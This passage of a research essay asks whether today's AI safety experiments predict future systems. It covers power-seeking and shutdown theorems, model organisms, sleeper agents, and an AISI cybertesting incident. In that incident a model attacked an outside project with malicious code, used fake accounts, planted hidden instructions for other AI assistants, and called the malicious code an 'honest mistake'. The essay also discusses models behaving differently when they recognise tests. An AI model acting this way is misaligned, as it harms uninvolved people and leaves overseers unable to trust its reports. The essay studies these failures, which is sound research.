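They also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to environments the agent can only partly see.

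### Is a recoverable model a mechanism?

An agent could consist of a gigantic table that lists an action for every combination of goal and past events. If the actions were good enough, the theorem would apply, and we could work out from the entries how often the door opens. But no entry contains that probability, and the agent never predicts anything. Another agent might simulate the door before each push and make exactly the same choices. Richens and colleagues accept that they proved the agent's choices encode a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan.

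No real computer could hold such a table for long goals, so a real agent must compute its actions from something more compact. This makes it more plausible that the agent has a model and uses it. But this is a further argument, about memory and training, and it doesn't show how the agent uses what it knows. For the Sokoban network, researchers examined and altered its internal numbers and found that it plans.

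The recovered model is therefore a fact about the agent's behavior and the information behind it. To match mechanisms, we'd also need to know the parts and processes that produce the behavior. Still, the theorem is stronger than some earlier ones. According to the good regulator theorem of 1970, anything that controls a system well is in some sense a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that this "model" could be a rule that prescribes the same action in every state. The probabilities their own method recovers must be close to the true ones. Their method is also the same for every agent, which avoids the problem Sutter and colleagues found, that a complicated enough map can find any algorithm in any network.

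An inspector could use the method on a future system without access to its weights, but only if the system tried to achieve the goals the inspector set. A system with a hidden aim might pick the wrong option on purpose, which would violate the method's assumption about performance. The method also takes the goal as given, so we can use it to find out what an agent knows but not what it wants, and deceptive alignment depends on what it wants.

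### Why most goals favor staying on

Another group of theorems does concern what agents want. They develop the idea of *instrumental convergence*, that agents with very different final goals will find the same things useful, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had argued for this informally. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of it. Its lead author is the Alex Turner who later asked Ruthenis for shared causal mechanisms.

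Suppose an agent has two choices. The first leads to one end state, permanent shutdown. The second keeps the agent running and lets it pick any of three other end states. The agent cares only about where it ends up. We don't know its goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so there is a 75% probability that the agent must keep running to reach its best end state. If the second choice offered 99 end states, the probability would be 99%.

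Turner and colleagues' general result doesn't depend on random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the agent does best by staying on. This is what the researchers mean by "most" reward functions favoring an action.

They define the power of a state as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the agent can expect 0.5 after the first choice and 0.75 after the second, so the second gives it more power. More power doesn't always make a choice better for most goals. Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives a counterexample with a lopsided distribution of rewards, where the choice that left the agent with less power was best for about 91% of goals. (An MDP, or Markov decision process,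 is a simple model of states and actions like the ones above.) The published theorems guarantee the connection only in certain environments, roughly those where one set of options contains a copy of the other plus additional options.

### Goals that nobody draws at random

The figure of 3/4 depends entirely on how we assigned the rewards:

| How the four end states get their rewards | Probability that the best one lies behind the second choice |
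|---|---|
| Four independent draws from one distribution | 3/4 |
| One draw for shutdown, and one that the other three share | 1/2 |
| Shutdown always gets the highest reward | 0 |
| One of the other three always gets the highest reward | 1 |

The second row could describe a household robot that can end up in any of three rooms but cares only about whether the dishes are clean. The extra rooms give it more options but don't make more goals favor staying on. The third row might result from training an agent to shut down on request, and the fourth from training it on a task it can finish only while it is running. Designers usually want a system to do something, so dropping the assumption of random rewards could make resistance to shutdown rarer or more common. If training produced the third row in 80% of cases and random rewards in the rest, the probability of resistance would be 0.2 × 3/4,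 or 15%.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad (2024) replies in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that this claim needs a separate argument. A theorem that makes no assumptions about the designers shows at most that they should use some judgment.

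In May 2023, Turner added a warning about a more basic problem to the top of the blog post. Turner wrote that the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do. An agent trained with rewards may or may not want them, just as the network trained to reach red doors might seek red things. So even if we knew exactly which rewards developers would use, we'd still have to know which goals those rewards produce. The counting arguments about scheming failed because they lacked the same information.

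### Agents that are far from optimal

The 2021 theorems also assume that the agent acts optimally for its rewards, which real agents rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops this assumption. In its example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, dying is best in two of the six possible orders. A similar result can hold for an agent that doesn't maximize anything, such as one that has a dial with six settings and dies only on the first.

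These agents are *retargetable*, meaning that we can rearrange any setting that leads to death, in at least one way and often in several, into one that leads to survival. Turner and Tadepalli proved that if each setting that leads to one kind of outcome corresponds in this way to *n* different settings that lead to another, at least *n* times as many settings favor the second kind. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that always runs into the ghost, because no setting changes what it does.

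Retargetability depends partly on ability. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts in a room with a key and can find a sword elsewhere. The learning algorithm DQN explored too little to get out of the first room, so no choice of rewards for these items would have produced an agent that left. A better algorithm that could explore three more rooms would produce an agent that stays if the key is worth more than the sword, and one that leaves if we swap their values. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods generally become more retargetable as they improve. If so, a weak agent that lets people turn it off is poor evidence about a stronger one, because the weak agent may have been unable to learn how to prevent shutdown.

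The theorem still counts every rearrangement of the settings equally, but developers choose their settings for a reason. Turner and Tadepalli also had to connect rewards with a trained agent's goals. They suggested that a highly capable agent may pursue goals represented inside it, and that different rewards would produce different goals. They called this speculation and cited the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization for it. Although the theorem doesn't refer to any architecture, applying it to a future AI requires a guess about what is inside that AI.

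### How much power, and at what cost

An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of money, which would help with many of Thorstad's goals. That doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would pursue power even if doing so would permanently disempower humanity. In the four-state example, staying on harms nobody, so the 3/4 doesn't measure how often an agent would pursue power despite such harm.

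Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* asks what rational agents would tend to do if their desires were random. As Thorstad summarizes the results, such agents tend to keep their options open, preserve their present desires and leave less to chance. This supports part of Bostrom's list, but none of these tendencies is the same as seeking power over people. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the second tendency, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence, but concludes that it may be of little use for predicting an agent's behavior unless we know something substantive about the agent's final goals. It finds the idea more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

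Thorstad also doubts that advanced agents would pursue one goal regardless of the harm, partly because language models already understand moral reasons. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible reasons. Like any reassuring result from a present model, this refusal is evidence about a superintelligence only if its cause would also be present in the superintelligence. What a model says about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it will do, and in simulated tests Anthropic's reward-seeking Claude model pursued a high score even when this harmed other organizations.

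### Which assumptions come back

A proof can show with certainty that any system meeting a theorem's assumptions will have a particular mechanism, which no finite number of experiments could do. But we still have to find out whether a real system will meet those assumptions. As in the earlier calculation about a future failure, much depends on *q*, which here is the probability that the future system meets them.

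For the world-model theorem, part of this is fairly easy once the system exists. Nobody knows the best possible success rate for most real tasks, but it can't exceed 100%, so an agent that succeeds 60% of the time has a failure rate *δ* of at most 0.4 on that task. The proof also needs only a small set of goals, so testers wouldn't have to try every goal. Treating the world as a finite set of states with fixed probabilities is harder to justify. But if the assumptions hold at least roughly, the conclusion applies to a brain-like system as much as to a language model.

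The power-seeking theorems give us a general reason to worry about shutdown, because it closes off options in almost any environment, whatever the agent consists of. To predict whether an agent will avoid shutdown, we also have to assume something about which goals training produces, whether the agent can find ways to achieve them, and what else it cares about. Researchers could estimate some of this by training many agents with realistic methods and counting how many avoid shutdown when it conflicts with their task. They could then use those frequencies in place of the equal weights in the theorem. But frequencies measured in present systems would apply to future ones only if future training shaped goals in a similar way.

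## What can researchers do while future mechanisms are unknown?

Researchers have to choose their experiments before anyone knows how future training will shape an AI's goals. If they design every experiment around one prediction and it turns out to be wrong, most of their results will lose their value. They can't avoid guessing, but several practices make their conclusions depend less on a single guess.

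### How much help does a failure need?

*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, by Hubinger and colleagues, proposes creating failures on purpose. The plan divides an AI takeover scenario into parts, such as a misaligned goal, deception and a model's knowledge of its own situation. Researchers would demonstrate each part separately and then combine them. They would start by giving the model a lot of help, even telling it what to do, and then remove the help step by step. A failure that needs less help is probably closer to happening without any.

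The proposal describes four degrees of realism:

| Degree | Example | What a positive result can show |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do it | Researchers prompt or train a model to behave well in training and badly afterwards | Models of this ability are capable of the failure |
| It happens in special circumstances | Researchers choose tasks where a cheat is easy to find | These circumstances can be enough to produce it |
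| It happens in normal training | A model learns to deceive its raters during ordinary chatbot training | Developers who train this way should expect it some of the time |
| It happens despite training against it | Developers penalize cheating, and the model learns to cheat only when nobody would notice | An obvious remedy fails and may hide the problem |

The model that Donnelly and colleagues trained to mark tests with a section sign belongs in the top row. Researchers can't use it to measure how often models recognize tests silently, but it is good for checking whether a detection method works, because they know what there is to detect. The 2025 reward-hacking study falls between the two middle rows, since the coding tasks came from real training but the researchers told the model about the cheats.

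Negative results are informative too. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that if ordinary safety training removed the deception from every model built to deceive, that would be evidence that such deception is unlikely to arise in practice. They didn't expect that result. In January 2024, Hubinger and other researchers reported in *Sleeper Agents* that some implanted triggers survived safety training.

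The scale measures realism only against the training methods of its time. If a later system learns in some other way, an artificial experiment that imitates that way of learning could be more relevant than a failure that arose in a chatbot's normal training. Experiments lower in the table are therefore better evidence about the next model, but not necessarily about a brain-like AI.

Hubinger and colleagues also wanted to map which features of training cause a failure. They called such a map a phase diagram, after the charts that show at which temperatures and pressures water is ice, liquid or steam. The axes might be how much adversarial training a model had (training on inputs designed to provoke bad behavior), how much it knew about its situation, how often training rewarded the wrong behavior, and how much computation it could do before answering. This is a systematic way to find scope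 conditions. Researchers wouldn't have to guess how future models will be trained, because they could look up whichever kind of training developers ended up planning.

Making such a map by testing those four factors at three settings each would take 81 training runs, or 243 with three random seeds per combination. The seeds matter, as the gap between Golechha and colleagues' two runs of one small model showed. Hundreds of runs are practical only with fairly small models, so researchers would have to extrapolate the map to large ones. The map would also not cover anything in future training that nobody had thought to vary.

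### One behavior, seven recipes

Researchers can also depend less on a guess by producing the same behavior in several ways and trusting only the conclusions that hold for all of them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a common use of model organisms, in which researchers give a model a secret habit and then see whether their tools for reading its internals can find it. The tools have often succeeded, which might mean that they work well or that the usual way of making these models leaves obvious traces.

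Szablewski and colleagues gave small language models three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They trained each habit in seven ways. Six of these came from using three methods with and without an equal amount of unrelated data: imitating sample conversations, training on invented documents, and learning from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better (direct preference optimization, or DPO). For the seventh, they went back to the model's original training and altered some of the data, to approximate how the model would have turned out if that data had always contained the habit.

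This produced 61 models from two model families, each with about a billion weights. The researchers then used some of them as teachers for another 96 models, which learned the habit from conversations the teachers generated.

A strong habit is easier to find than a weak one, so the researchers adjusted the training until different versions showed the habit about equally often. With a few exceptions, the rates were within six percentage points of the rate for the version with the altered original data. Outside the intended context, the habits appeared in only 0.14% of answers on average.

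The researchers applied four tools. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another network's internal numbers. Activation steering exaggerates the changes training made to those numbers, which may make the habit show up in answers on other subjects. The logit lens translates the numbers at each layer into the words they make more likely, and the Jacobian lens refines this method to work better in early layers.

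The tools found the same habit much more easily after some training methods than after others. No ranking of the methods held across all habits, tools and model families. The most consistent patterns were that habits built into the original training were often harder to find than habits added afterwards, and that habits learned from a teacher were usually much harder still. A tool's success on one model organism is therefore weak evidence that it would find the same behavior in a model that had acquired it naturally.

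In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace suggested that some training recipes damage the model. They compared two cake-baking models from the earlier collection that each showed the habit 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. They argue that a model organism should keep its general abilities, and that it should write and compute much as the original model did. None of the eleven earlier projects they surveyed had fully reported how well its models could still hold an ordinary conversation.

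Wang and colleagues also examined 80 published models that followed a hidden rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car. On the researchers' scales, where the original model scores 100%, these models scored 85.7% for conversation and 46.7% for how natural their written reasoning looked. Retraining them with DPO brought back much of what they had lost. The researchers also recommend averaging the weights of the finished model organism with those of the original,

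new weights = (1 − *λ*) × original + *λ* × organism,

where a smaller *λ* restores more of the original model at the cost of a weaker habit.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether realistic models are harder to interpret. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, more realistic training often made the habit harder to detect. But when Wang and colleagues reanalyzed 19 of the same models, the logit lens worked better on the models that had stayed closer to the original. Its success correlated with the models' scores on a general knowledge test (0.76) and with their conversational ability (0.61).

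This may be because the papers use different standards of realism. Szablewski and colleagues imitated the way a habit might arise, while Wang and colleagues measured how normal the finished model was. A habit could enter a model in a realistic way and still be hard to read. Among Wang and colleagues' models, the more damaged ones were also harder to read, but with 19 models and three habits, a correlation can't show that damage was the cause. Until somebody tests the two kinds of realism separately, "it worked on a realistic model organism" could mean either that the habit arose in a realistic way or that the finished model was close to normal.

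Given these results, researchers can't assume that two models share a circuit-level mechanism just because they show the same behavior at the same rate. A tool that finds a habit in all seven versions deserves more trust than one that finds it only in the version that is easiest to make. But agreement among recipes has the same limit as agreement among laboratory fluids in the black-hole debate. All the models were small transformers, and researchers had deliberately given each one its habit, so we would learn little from an eighth recipe of that sort about a system that shares none of those features.

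### Listing what is different

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI addressed the gap between present experiments and future systems more directly in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know much more than they do. Nobody could test that yet, so the researchers had a weak model supervise a strong one. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a GPT-2-level model, and GPT-4 did better than its supervisor. When training also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

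They then listed ways in which the real problem would differ. Future models may be very good at imitating human mistakes, because they will have read so much human writing, whereas GPT-4 may find a small model's mistakes harder to imitate. A student that can easily copy its supervisor's errors may learn them. The other main difference is that GPT-4 had already read text by people who could do the tasks, so weak supervision only had to bring out abilities that people had in effect already shown it, but no human text demonstrates superhuman abilities. Both differences suggest that the experiment could make the real problem look easier than it is.

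Like the comparisons in comparative process tracing, a list like this helps researchers see where a difference would change the outcome. Burns and colleagues partly tested the second item. They had a weak image classifier supervise stronger networks that had learned from unlabeled pictures, and these networks also outperformed their supervisor. So the effect doesn't depend entirely on earlier examples of people doing the task.

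Later research made the first item more pressing. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that a strong model gains more from a weak supervisor when the two have learned different things. They also found that different models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If future AI supervisors make the same mistakes as the systems they supervise, the gains that Burns and colleagues measured may shrink.

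Wang and colleagues' checks on model organisms extend this practice by measuring some of the differences between the experiment and a normal model. These measurements are more useful than caveats at the end of a paper, because readers can see from them when a difference is too large to ignore.

Researchers can only list differences they think of. Before the TGN1412 trial, nobody had listed the type of immune cell that carried the drug's target receptor in humans but not in monkeys. For a system with an unknown architecture, the list will probably omit the most important differences. A long list can also give a false sense of security unless researchers say which way each difference would push the result and how they could check.

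### A failure nobody built

Researchers can also state rival explanations of a present failure and see which best predicts how the next generation of models behaves. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 shows how this could work and how hard it is.

AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

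In the worst run, the model attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called this an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it, and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real harm.

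This failure is close to the most realistic degree on the scale from *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, because nobody had planned it and Anthropic had trained the model to behave well. The drawback is that nobody knew why the model had done what it did, whereas researchers who build a model organism know at least what they put into it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI was still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real.

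AISI's later investigation and Anthropic's statements suggest four explanations, which could be true in combination. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company named two of them, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and said that it had described both in documents about earlier models. AISI didn't derive predictions about later models from these explanations, but it is possible to do so:

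| Explanation | Prediction for later models |
|---|---|
| Honest mistake: the model lacked good evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider | Models that reason better, or have clearer information, will attack less |
| Motivated reasoning: training rewarded finished tasks, so the model's reasoning drifts toward whatever conclusion lets it continue | While that pressure lasts, models will keep making errors that favor continuing, perhaps with better excuses |
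| Indifference: when a task is at stake, harm to outsiders carries little weight | Attacks will increase with ability, because mainly practical obstacles prevent them |
| Narrow training: what the model learned about good conduct in conversation doesn't carry over to long tasks | Good conduct will spread to long tasks only if developers train for it there |

### Testing the explanations on the same model

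*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the full AISI report, first considers whether the attack resulted from a mistake. On long tasks, software regularly replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer.

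With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With 16 facts, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. With the same 16 facts and a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

This is strong evidence that an honest mistake isn't the whole explanation. An explicit ban stopped most of the attacks after facts about harm had stopped none, which also seems significant. A model that cared mainly about what its instructions allowed would behave this way, but so would a model that needed an excuse to attack and lost it under the ban.

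The excuses suggest motivated reasoning. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, in 90% of its answers it treated a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of answers, it cited the date, 2026, which was correct. Some of its arguments were circular, such as that the exercise must have a solution and no other route had worked, so this route must be the intended one.

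Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 types of bad argument, all favoring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models used such arguments less often, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. But the researchers drew up the catalogue after reading the models' answers, and those answers may not reveal what caused the earlier attack. They had only preliminary evidence of the same pattern in the chain of thought.

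In many attacks, the model gave no excuse. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model attacked. Indifference is a simpler explanation for the other runs than motivated reasoning, unless the model was weighing the harm without writing about it.

There is also evidence of narrow training. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. AISI couldn't determine whether training caused the gap because it didn't know what the training contained.

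The investigators had the model, its full written reasoning, repeated replays and the developer's cooperation, but still couldn't settle on a mechanism. They think motivated reasoning is likely, but describe their evidence about its cause as relatively indirect. Mechanism matching usually seems difficult because the future system's internals are unknown, but in this case the present system's mechanism was uncertain too.

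This uncertainty matters for monitoring. Anthropic concluded after a similar incident that one of its monitors probably wouldn't have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. If the cause is motivated reasoning, a model that isn't trying to hide anything may still mislead software that reads its chain of thought. If the cause is indifference, the absence of any thought about harm might be a warning sign.

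### What the successors did

AISI also built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a legitimate target, and recorded how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. A classifier then sorted the reasons that the models gave when they held back:

| Developer | Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
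| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |

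GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, but they gave very different reasons for holding back. GPT-5.5 did so mostly because it found no workable way to attack. Anyone who read its reasoning could have predicted that more capable successors would attack more often, as they did, whereas its score alone would have suggested that they would be safe. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI found the increase by testing GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

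The same reasoning would have given a wrong prediction for Anthropic's models. Mythos 5 also held back from attacking mainly because of obstacles, so the indifference explanation predicts that more capable successors would attack more. Instead, attacks almost disappeared. Either Anthropic changed whatever had caused the attacks, or something else suppressed them.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models held back because they recognized a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. AISI's reading of the transcripts suggests that models generally don't attack when they suspect such a test.

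A rough calculation shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose a successor never attacks when it recognizes a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5. If *s* is the share of runs in which it recognizes the test, its attack rate is

0.60 × (1 − *s*).

*s* would have to be above 99% to bring the rate down to Mythos 5.1's 0.3%. If the model recognized clearly fewer tests than that, its behavior must also have improved in the tests it didn't recognize.

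Nobody has published a value of *s* that would settle this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the nearest figures, from Anthropic's own audits. Investigators who examined the models' internals in those audits linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. If AISI's exercises gave similar figures, recognition could account for only part of the decline. But those exercises may be easier to recognize as tests. A model might also become suspicious just when it finds a convenient outsider to attack, so that it recognizes the test in nearly all the runs where it finds one and few of the others. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

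GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem. In 89% of runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought there was nobody to harm. AISI left it out of the main analysis of the July incident because its awareness of the simulation was so high.

Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to take bad behavior seriously when a model says that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said this in a case that involved a real person. In 0.76% of OpenAI's internal use, where the work was real, the company found its models reasoning that they were in a simulation. A model can therefore hurt someone even if it believes that nobody will get hurt.

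### Predictions before the next release

AISI's researchers had to develop their explanations after the incident because nobody had expected it. But an explanation can't be fairly tested on the same transcripts that it was based on. Researchers can test it fairly on the next generation of models, provided they publish their predictions before they see the results.

Those predictions have to depend on what changes in training. If Anthropic stopped rewarding models for tasks they finished by improper means, and changed nothing else, the motivated-reasoning explanation would predict fewer one-sided excuses as well as fewer attacks. If it instead added only more examples of good conduct in conversation, the narrow-training explanation would predict better answers to questions but about as many attacks. A real successor differs from its predecessor in dozens of ways, so outsiders who see only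 the two finished models can't tell which change mattered. Developers could train two copies of a small model with a single difference in their training, or at least tell outside testers what they changed between models.

The predictions also have to distinguish a model that behaves well from one that only recognizes tests. Researchers could run each exercise in several versions, with stronger and weaker signs that it is a test, and predict how the attack rate will vary. As the signs weaken, the rate should stay low if the new model has become better behaved, but rise toward that of Mythos 5 if it only recognizes tests. Checking the model's written reasoning for suspicion wouldn't be enough, since Donnelly and colleagues' model recognized tests without mentioning them.

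Correct predictions about the next model would be good evidence for a mechanism, because rival explanations would have had a fair chance to do better. The same predictions would be weaker evidence about a model five generations later, and weaker still about one built on different principles. Researchers can measure how quickly their predictions become less reliable by making some about models two or three releases ahead and models from other developers, and recording how often they are wrong.
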